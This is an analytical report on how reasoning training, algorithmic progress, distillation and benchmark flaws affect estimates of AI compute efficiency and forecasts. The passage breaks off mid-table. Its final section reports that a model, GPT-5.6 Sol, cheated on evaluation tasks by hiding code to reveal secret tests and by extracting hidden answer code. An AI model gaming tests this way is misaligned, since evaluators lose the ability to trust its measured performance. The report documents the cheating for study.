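Adding reasoning training to the count changes the efficiency gain in a simple way. If a reasoning model matches an ordinary model with G times its pre-training compute, and its reasoning training takes r times its pre-training compute, then

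net gain = G / (1 + r)

Suppose reasoning training starts at 10% of the base model's compute and grows to 10 and then 100 times that amount. Total compute is then 1.1, 2 and 11 times the base. If G stays at 10, the net gain falls from 9.1 to 5 and then to 0.9, so in the last case the developer would have done slightly better with ordinary pre-training.

But G would probably not stay at 10, since developers increase reasoning training to raise scores. How much it rises has to be measured. Ord makes what he calls an educated guess that reinforcement learning has to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from a hundredfold increase in pre-training. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would then multiply G by about 2.2.

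Khatri and colleagues measured the returns directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 processor hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on similar problems they had held back. The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

In the fitted curve, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well, including in the longest run of 100,000 hours.

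For their preferred method, B was about 2. The model then achieves 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 90% at three times that compute and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point. The return therefore depends on where a developer is on the curve, so the example can give very different results. The last two columns of the table assume that the base model scores 20%, that reasoning training with 10% of the base model's compute raises the score to 40%, and that each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 1 to the log-odds.

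| Reasoning training, relative to pre-training | Total compute | Net gain if G stays at 10 | Net gain by Ord's rule | Net gain starting halfway to the ceiling | Net gain starting 90% of the way there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10.8 | 33 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |

The first tenfold increase in reasoning training can be an excellent use of compute or a poor one. The second lowers the net gain in every column, because reasoning training now makes up most of the total, so increasing it tenfold multiplies total compute by 5.5. G would have to rise at least 5.5-fold to keep the net gain from falling, which can't happen near a ceiling.

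Developers can raise the ceiling, though. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The table holds the method and the model fixed, but no leading developer keeps both fixed for long.

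Khatri and colleagues did not measure how the returns change with pre-training compute, though they suggest it as future work. The conversion rate between the two kinds of compute in the last two columns is therefore an assumption. Their test problems also resembled the training problems.

Training a model on one kind of task can make it worse at others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 maths problems to train a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model of similar size. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. How well an early curve predicted later training also depended on the mixture of training problems and on the test. A value of G from a maths benchmark therefore can't be applied to a model's work in general, even if the compute is known exactly.

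### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue this trend. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

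Epoch AI illustrates the reason with round numbers. In its example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training to equal overall performance. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of 9.2. Epoch AI assumed the tenfold gain to get the $20 million, so the example doesn't independently confirm that gain.

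OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments on such a large model, and the problems to train it on, while Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5.

A forecast based on pre-training would have greatly overestimated the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. Even with the correct figure, it would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 on the ECI, but GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6.

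The same kind of forecast had worked for GPT-4.5. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all released within eight months, to predict how much GPT-4.5 would gain over GPT-4 from ten times the pre-training. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. Pre-training was still bringing the expected returns, so GPT-5's lead must have come from something the curve leaves out. Reasoning training is the obvious candidate, though OpenAI may also have improved its data and pre-training methods.

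### Experiments and failed runs

GPT-5 may have needed less compute than GPT-4.5 for its final training run and more for its development. Epoch AI considers this likely because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 9.6% of such spending at OpenAI in 2024. They found similar shares at two Chinese developers that had to publish their costs before selling shares on the stock market: 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. (These are shares of money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of FLOP is probably lower.)

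Including experiments could make the efficiency gain almost disappear. Suppose an ordinary model takes 10 units of compute for its final run and 94 for everything else, roughly OpenAI's split, and a reasoning model that matches it takes 1.1 units for its final run. If the reasoning model also needs 94 units for everything else, the totals are 104 and 95.1, and the gain falls from 9.1 times to 1.09 times.

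Counting all of a company's research compute toward one model is too harsh, since much of that research serves later models or leads to nothing. If the compute used for experiments scaled in proportion to the final run, it would cancel out and leave the gain at 9.1. Reasoning models might need more experiments than usual, because developers have to find out which problems and reward methods work. No company has published a breakdown that would show whether they do.

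### What the undisclosed figures leave open

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute in two main ways. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls them hardware-based and parameter-based. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. The parameter-based method uses the number of parameters and training tokens. The developers of most leading models publish none of these numbers.

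Epoch AI also estimates training compute from benchmark scores, using S-curves fitted to models with known compute. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute can vary widely with the method used. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 a value of 6.4 × 10^25, apparently inferred from its scores. To estimate OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30% of peak speed, those chips would perform between 9 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is entirely above the listed value.

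Epoch AI's list also gives a value of 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, the base model in Ho and Berg's best-known comparison. Epoch AI seems to have inferred this value from benchmark scores. An efficiency gain calculated from such a value is partly circular, because it judges the model's scores against a compute estimate derived from those scores.

Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because reasoning training and longer answers change the relationship between compute and scores. It lists o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without a number. In its spending estimate, Epoch AI assumes that reasoning training for OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. That range has little effect on the result, lowering a gain of 10 to between 9.9 and 7.7. A range from 10% to ten times the base model's compute, which is conceivable for a model released in 2026,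 would lower it to between 9.1 and 0.9.

The list contains no model from 2026. To calculate the gain for one, an outsider would need its pre-training and reasoning-training compute, and the scores of recent ordinary models for comparison. Developers don't publish either compute figure for their leading models, and the last record-setting ordinary model in Epoch AI's data is GPT-4.5, from February 2025.

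## Whether one efficiency figure holds for small and large models

The tenfold gain of the first reasoning models applies to later and larger ones only if the gain is the same at every amount of training compute. Developers don't publish compute figures for their newest models, so estimates may rely on this assumption. The gains from some of the most important improvements in language models change with the amount of training compute, and nobody has properly tested whether the gain from reasoning training does too. In this section, "earlier" means at less training compute, mostly pre-training compute because the studies below rarely had figures for reasoning training.

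### The sideways shift

A single efficiency factor holds at every scale only if, on a graph of an index of general ability against the logarithm of training compute, the new method moves the whole line left by the same distance. For example, the old method might gain 10 index points per tenfold increase in compute, and the new one might score 5 points more at every scale. The old method would then need 10^(5/10), or about 3.2, times the compute to catch up, whether the model is small or large.

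Suppose instead that the new method makes the line steeper. Both methods score zero at 10^20 FLOP. Above that, the old one gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and the new one gains 12.

- At 10^22 FLOP, the new method scores 24. The old method needs 2.4 tenfold increases to score 24, which takes 10^22.4 FLOP. The gain is 10^0.4, or about 2.5.
- At 10^25 FLOP, the new method scores 60. The old method needs 10^26 FLOP, so the gain is 10.

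The new method's efficiency gain depends on scale, so any single figure for it is right at only one scale. Even at that scale, the figure depends on whether we start from the old model's budget or the new one's. An old model with 10^25 FLOP scores 50, and the new method reaches 50 with 6.8 times less compute, so the gain is 6.8. If the new model has the 10^25 FLOP instead, the old method needs 10 times as much compute to match its score, so the gain is 10.

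A steeper line can also be mistaken for continuing invention. After developers adopt the new method, their measured advantage over the old one grows by a factor of 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute, even if they change nothing else.

### Experiments with small models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such changes of slope by training three kinds of small language model: an LSTM (the standard design before the Transformer), a modern Transformer, and a "retro" Transformer with four components returned to their early versions. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. The team trained them all on the same web text and tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately for each kind.

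They then fitted a power law to the lowest loss each kind reached at each amount of compute:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated lowest possible loss on that text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the newer components save a roughly constant share of compute. The LSTM becomes less efficient relative to the modern Transformer as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times the modern Transformer's compute to get within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, and 29 times to get within 2.5. The exponents imply that this ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

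Gundlach and colleagues calculated a second scale-dependent gain without training any models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that parameters and training text should grow about equally. According to the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, the older rule wastes little at 10^20 FLOP, where the correction is worth a factor of 1.2. The factor is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. (This assumes that developers actually followed the older rule, which is unknown for many models.)

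The budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the one they use for 2023. At that scale, their total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360:

- a factor of 352 from the change to the Transformer
- a factor of 3.7 from the better balance of parameters and text
- a factor of 2.6 from everything else

At 10^16 FLOP, the total efficiency gain would be only about 20-fold, so someone training tiny models has gained far less from a decade of research than someone training large ones.

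The total of 3,360 is very uncertain because it comes from extending the fitted lines far beyond the experiments. When the team made the gap between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, raised the same objection to an earlier version of the paper, which used experiments below 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about 10^23. The slope might change in between. The finding that the LSTM scales worse is much more reliable than any particular number at 10^22 FLOP.

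An earlier set of tests gave similar results for the smaller improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, describes how Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab used a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to measure how much compute each change saved at equal loss. Three changes that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The team estimated from the literature that the Transformer reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models.

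The XLab team tested only one size of model, so they relied largely on other people's papers to decide which methods depend on scale. One of their three changes was FlashAttention, which, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, so the factor of 3.5 may overstate the saving in FLOP. Neither team tested reasoning training.

### What the experiments leave out

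In February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on an online forum, used the paper to argue that most reported progress in algorithms is an artifact of scale. Its author thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, better core algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. The author attributes the rest of the apparent progress to better data, or to developers using ever more compute with a design they already had.

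One commenter objected that the paper tested about six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40. DeepSeek-V3 and other recent models use many that the paper omits, including an optimiser called Muon, which the commenter estimated doubles efficiency by itself. A member of the paper's team replied that these methods were outside its scope because it was meant to explain progress only up to the middle of 2023. That is a fair defence, but it means the paper can't show how methods from the reasoning-model period behave.

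Another commenter doubted that gains from scale would show up as progress in the older statistical estimates. The data include models of different sizes from different years, so comparing models at equal compute should show whether newer ones are better. This argument is right in principle, but the commenter conceded that compute and release date rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

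The paper may also understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. It uses a constant gain of 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20x at only 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

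Some gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought also cites a paper on filtering training data, which found that removing poor text helps small training runs, but that it is best not to filter at all with enough compute. A method that looks good in a small experiment can therefore be useless in a large one, and vice versa.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Efficiency estimates also differ because people use the same phrase for two quantities. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an earlier model's score. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models at a given amount of compute.

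Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because measuring it requires only scores, dates and compute estimates for existing models. Measuring frontier progress requires a comparison with a model that nobody trained, such as a GPT-4-sized model trained with 2019 methods.

The cost of matching an existing model can fall faster than the leading developer's own efficiency improves. A developer that is catching up knows that the target is possible, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The leader has none of these advantages, so a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of matching last year's model doesn't mean that the leader gets the equivalent of ten times the compute each year.

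### Why the yearly estimates differ

The estimates in Epoch AI's list differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) has the lowest central figure in the table below. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher) followed in December 2025.

| Estimate | Mainly measures | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
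|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, main method | Benchmark scores | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct method | Benchmark scores | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 16 times | – |
| MIRI, weighted average | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 60 times | – |

The figure of 3 leaves out everything that happens after pre-training, including reasoning training. It is also based on how well models predict text, and post-training can raise benchmark scores a great deal without improving their text prediction. A higher figure for benchmark scores in 2023–2025 therefore doesn't contradict it.

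The 2024 estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, a weakness Ho acknowledges. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, the statistics can't separate the effects of compute and methods on results. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated yearly growth as much as nine times too high.

The main method behind the figure of 6 first uses model families to estimate how many index points a tenfold increase in compute adds. It then measures how many points newer models gain at equal compute and converts that gain into a compute factor. If newer models gain 12 points a year and a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the yearly factor is 10^(12/15), or 6.3. At the same yearly gain, the factor is 16 if a tenfold increase adds 10 points, and 4 if it adds 20.

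That slope came from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, which is one reason for the wide range. The method also applies the slope to every developer and every year, so it assumes that newer methods shift the line sideways without changing its slope. If newer methods have made the line steeper, the result is an average over the scales the data cover.

### The MIRI method step by step

Scher avoided the slope altogether. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, he did the following:

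- List the models that reached the level, in order of release.
- Keep only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list.
- Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates.
- Read the yearly fall in compute from the slope.

The median slope across the levels was a fall by a factor of 16 a year (1.21 orders of magnitude). Scher also calculated an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more. That average was a fall by a factor of 57 a year (1.76 orders of magnitude), which he rounded to 60.

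The yearly factor was 2 at a score of 50 but about 30,000 at 45. The first model to reach 45 was Grok-3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth as much. Grok-3 was an inefficient starting point, so the line through it is too steep and overstates how fast efficiency improved.

Dropping that one level from the weighted average lowers the factor from 57 to about 25, while removing only Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers it to 44. The median of 16 doesn't change much in either case. Statistics such as I-squared would add little here, because several levels have only two or three models.

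According to MIRI's summary, Scher expected an overall factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Ho guessed a factor of 10 for all of training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Ho's range lies within Scher's, so the two estimates are largely consistent.

A more serious objection is that part of the fall in training compute is a move to inference compute. The later models on Scher's lists are more likely to have had reasoning training, and he used their scores at the highest reasoning setting. One critic argued that training compute used to be a good guide to the total compute needed to reach a score, but that this is no longer true for reasoning models.

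Scher replied that reasoning is a genuine improvement in method, as the Transformer was. He also thinks inference costs matter little for the dangers that concern him, because a malicious user can spend a few dollars more on a task. The critic answered that the costs do matter for ordinary commercial work. Both are right, because they are discussing different uses. The figure of 16 to 60 describes how quickly the training budget needed for a given score falls, and it is a poor guide to total compute.

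Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, and outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But Qwen3-30B-A3B cost more to run because it generated many more tokens at a similar price per token.

Much of that saving seems to have come from pre-training, perhaps from better data, since the two base models also scored close to each other on a different set of tests before any reasoning training. A tenfold gain from reasoning training would, however, be enough to explain the whole saving on its own.

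Better data could explain much of the overall yearly progress. Ho notes that a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs are not that different. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when data and model size are held fixed. Data, larger scale and post-training could account for the gap between 1.6 and the higher figures.

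### Distillation

One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student can imitate worked answers that it would rarely or never have found on its own. It therefore looks extremely efficient, because the usual count of training compute includes only the student's.

DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. The gain is about 33-fold for the student alone. Including the teacher brings the total to 1.03 times BERT's compute, so the gain disappears. If ten students share one teacher, each accounts for 0.13 times BERT's compute, and the gain is 7.7-fold.

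Whether an estimate should include distilled models depends on the kind of progress it measures. Scher includes them in his estimate of catch-up progress because a company that can already use a teacher model's outputs doesn't have to repeat the teacher's training. Leaving them out makes more sense for frontier progress, because the developer of the best model has no better teacher to learn from. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because they wanted to relate a model's ability to its own training compute, though including them gave similar results.

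In the forum debate, one commenter argued that distillation can improve efficiency only once, and that after developers adopt it, small models should improve at the same pace as large ones. The post's author replied that teacher models keep getting better. If a new teacher can bring a 40-billion-parameter student to a level that required a 100-billion-parameter student with an older teacher, the compute needed for that level keeps falling. The reply is convincing for catch-up progress, but it means the students' progress depends on someone continuing to train better teachers.

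DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same small model, a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on answers written by R1. The copy trained on R1's answers did clearly better on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and training it took less compute, not counting the compute used to train R1.

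DeepSeek could use R1 to train the small model only because it had already applied reinforcement learning to a much larger one, so that result is not evidence that reinforcement learning is inefficient. The comparison does suggest that a given amount of reasoning training may be better used on a strong base model, whose abilities a developer can then transfer to smaller models.

### Stronger base models

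Reasoning training should work better on stronger models, because weak models learn from far fewer of the hard questions. In DeepSeek's method, a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts fail. A model that answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The chance is 15% at a success rate of 1%, and 81% at a success rate of 10%.

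Easy questions cause the opposite problem, because a strong model gets all 16 right. A test of scale dependence would need questions hard enough for the strongest model but still possible for the weakest.

Forethought reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and found it suggestive but inconclusive. Several studies report that reinforcement learning on small models levels off at much lower scores than on larger ones, and Khatri and colleagues found the same. But nobody has published a curve of the gain against pre-training compute, like the one for the LSTM and the Transformer. Forethought adds that an experiment to measure this curve would be hard to design, because reasoning training comes after many other stages that would also have to be held constant. The most valuable effect of reasoning training may also be on unfamiliar problems, for which there is no agreed test.

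Boizard and colleagues' almost fourfold gain in mathematics, however, was for a very small model, so small models can benefit when they don't have to find the solutions themselves. And by the 16-attempt measure, the larger models in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments gained little from reinforcement learning.

Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate comes from two developers' large base models, so it can't show how the gain changes with scale. If reasoning training behaved like the steeper line in the example at the start of this section, a gain of 10 at 10^25 FLOP would shrink to 4 at 10^23 and grow to 25 at 10^27. If it behaved like data filtering, the gain would be largest for small models and might vanish for the biggest.

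## Whether the test scores are comparable

Calculating a forecast error or a compute-equivalent gain assumes that two scores come from the same test, taken in the same way, which is often not true. A new harness, a second attempt or a corrected answer key can raise a score without any change to the model, and the rise can look like early progress or a saving in training compute. In this section, "earlier" can mean at an earlier date or with less training compute, because a change in the test affects both kinds of comparison.

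### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC Prize's benchmark, is a set of simple games that come without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which came out on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, gives its scores at six levels of reasoning effort on two harnesses:

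| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Training compute is the same in every row.

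OpenAI had already seen this effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argues that its models are trained and deployed with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it understates their ability. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same interface.

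A forecast should be judged against the score from the harness the forecaster specified or, if they specified none, the harness behind the scores they extrapolated. A forecast that extended the trend from Sol's official 7.8% should therefore be compared with 62.7%, and a forecast of the best score any system would reach by any means should be compared with 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes scores from two harnesses. The rise on the same harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

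Mixing scores from different harnesses would ruin a compute estimate. If log-odds rise by 1 per tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier examples, going from 62.7% to 99.9% takes 2.4 million times the compute. Comparing the two harnesses at maximum effort, where the higher score is 98.6%, lowers the factor to about 5,400. The score isn't a share of questions answered, so these numbers only indicate the size of the problem. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the 1.3-point difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could easily be chance, yet it changes the factor 450-fold.

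The measured benefit of longer thinking also depends on the harness. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points on the Standard harness and 1.9 on the Provider Adapter harness, although scores on the latter start at 96.7% and have little room to rise. The Astra runs also exceeded the $10,000 cap per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. They cost $17,332 to $23,457 on the Provider Adapter harness and $26,098 to $49,791 on the Standard harness.

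The designers of a harness built for one particular game may have done part of the model's work. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter harness contains no strategies for particular games, so this objection doesn't apply to Astra's score of 99.9%.

FrontierMath scores vary in the same way. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, reports that OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored over 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such gaps, including a more powerful harness, more inference compute and a different selection of problems (180 in one version, 290 in the other).

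Even scores from a single tester may not be comparable. Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025 and reran only some recent models, so some of the 22-point gain between o3 and the end of that year may come from the larger limit. Epoch AI also marked a problem wrong when repeated connection failures kept a model from finishing it. This affected 3 of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 problems and could have lowered its score by up to 6 points.

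### One attempt or several

Some tests score a single attempt at each question (pass@1). Under pass@k, a question counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so a grader who knows the answer has to pick out the successful attempt. A majority vote selects one answer from many attempts without such a grader, but generating the attempts takes a lot of compute.

The difference between the two scores depends on how a model's successes are spread across the questions. A model that averages 50% might solve half the questions every time and the rest never, in which case five attempts would still solve only 50% of them. If it has an even chance on every question, at least one of five attempts will succeed on about 97% of them. Real models fall in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.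 If it had a one-in-eight chance on every problem, it would have solved about eleven across both runs.

Counting a problem as solved if any model has ever solved it raises the score further. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once by October 2025. The AI Digest survey instead used the best ordinary score at the end of that year, 40.7%. The median forecast of 40% was therefore less than a point too low under the survey's rule, but it would have been at least 17 points too low if any success by any model had counted.

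Forecasters usually write down rules for which scores count in advance. The prediction-market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* excludes pass@k because mathematicians have to commit to one answer. It also excludes runs that cost more than paying a person to do the same task, and allows scores raised by leaked problems to be adjusted or disqualified.

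For SWE-bench Verified, AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* rejected o3's announced score of 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts. AI Digest reasoned that a human programmer can't check a fix against the hidden tests before submitting it. The best accepted score in December 2024 was 62%.

The rejected score may still have influenced the forecasts. Epoch AI found that some respondents started from a best score of about 72% and expected rapid growth. Going from 71.7% to the median forecast of 88% multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. The same growth in odds from 62% would give 82.5%, close to the actual 80.9%. The mix-up could explain at most this 5.5-point difference between the forecasts, since many people answered before o3's announcement and others started from 55%.

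### Faulty questions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insist on details that the task doesn't require. One set of tests looks for a function by name, although the problem description never mentions the name, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
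- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One description covers a single fault, while its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones that models often failed. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The survey's median forecast of 88% and Pimpale and colleagues' 87% would both have been impossible, and the actual 80.9% would be 97% of the maximum. Progress on this benchmark may therefore have seemed late only because few sound problems were left to solve.

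However, the limit isn't strict. Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey had doubted that faults kept scores near 80%. He cited analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and noted that models had solved 87% of the problems at least once. OpenAI's review of the difficult problems is stronger evidence about the faults, but it also confirms that models can get past some of them, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

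OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. The automated review found 200 broken tasks among 731, and human engineers found 249. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score between 66% and 73%, so at least 8 to 14 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks raise scores rather than lower them, because their tests accept incomplete repairs.

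FrontierMath had a similar problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly the same.

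In October 2025, Epoch AI judged that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. If a third of the problems were unsolvable as written, the 57% that models had already solved was about 85% of the solvable ones. Flawed problems therefore probably explain a large part of the models' apparent limit.

### How a hidden ceiling changes the compute estimate

Suppose that 16% of a test's questions are unsolvable, roughly the share found in SWE-bench Verified. One ordinary model solves 50% of the solvable questions, and another, trained with ten times the compute, solves 73%, so their log-odds on those questions differ by 1. Their published scores, which count every question, are 42% and 61%. A forecaster who doesn't know that some questions are unsolvable fits an S-curve that rises to 100% and gets a slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute instead of 1.

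The next table shows what that forecaster gets by using the curve to convert a reasoning model's score into compute. Both compute columns are in multiples of the larger ordinary model's compute.

| Sound questions solved | Published score | True compute equivalent | Equivalent read from the faulty curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1% | 74.0% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 95.3% | 80.0% | 100 | 15 |
| 98.2% | 82.5% | 1,000 | 24 |

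The hidden ceiling makes reasoning models look less efficient than they are, and the error grows as their scores approach the ceiling. It also makes forecasts look too optimistic, because a forecast curve that runs to 100% keeps rising after the real scores have flattened.

The error can also go the other way. If the ordinary models were already at 74% and 80%, the faulty curve would have a slope of only 0.34. A newer model that scored 90%, perhaps because its training data included the hidden requirements, would appear equivalent to an ordinary model with more than 200 times the larger model's compute.

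Comparing scores from before and after a correction is just as misleading. The first model in the table scores 74% on the faulty test and 88% on the corrected one. On a curve with a slope of 1, that difference would look like a ninefold gain in compute, the same as Ho and Berg's estimate for o1, even though the model had not changed.

### When a model cheats

Another choice that affects the score is what to do when a model passes a task dishonestly. METR (2026) ran into this in June with GPT-5.6 Sol. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and calculated Sol's 50%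 time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
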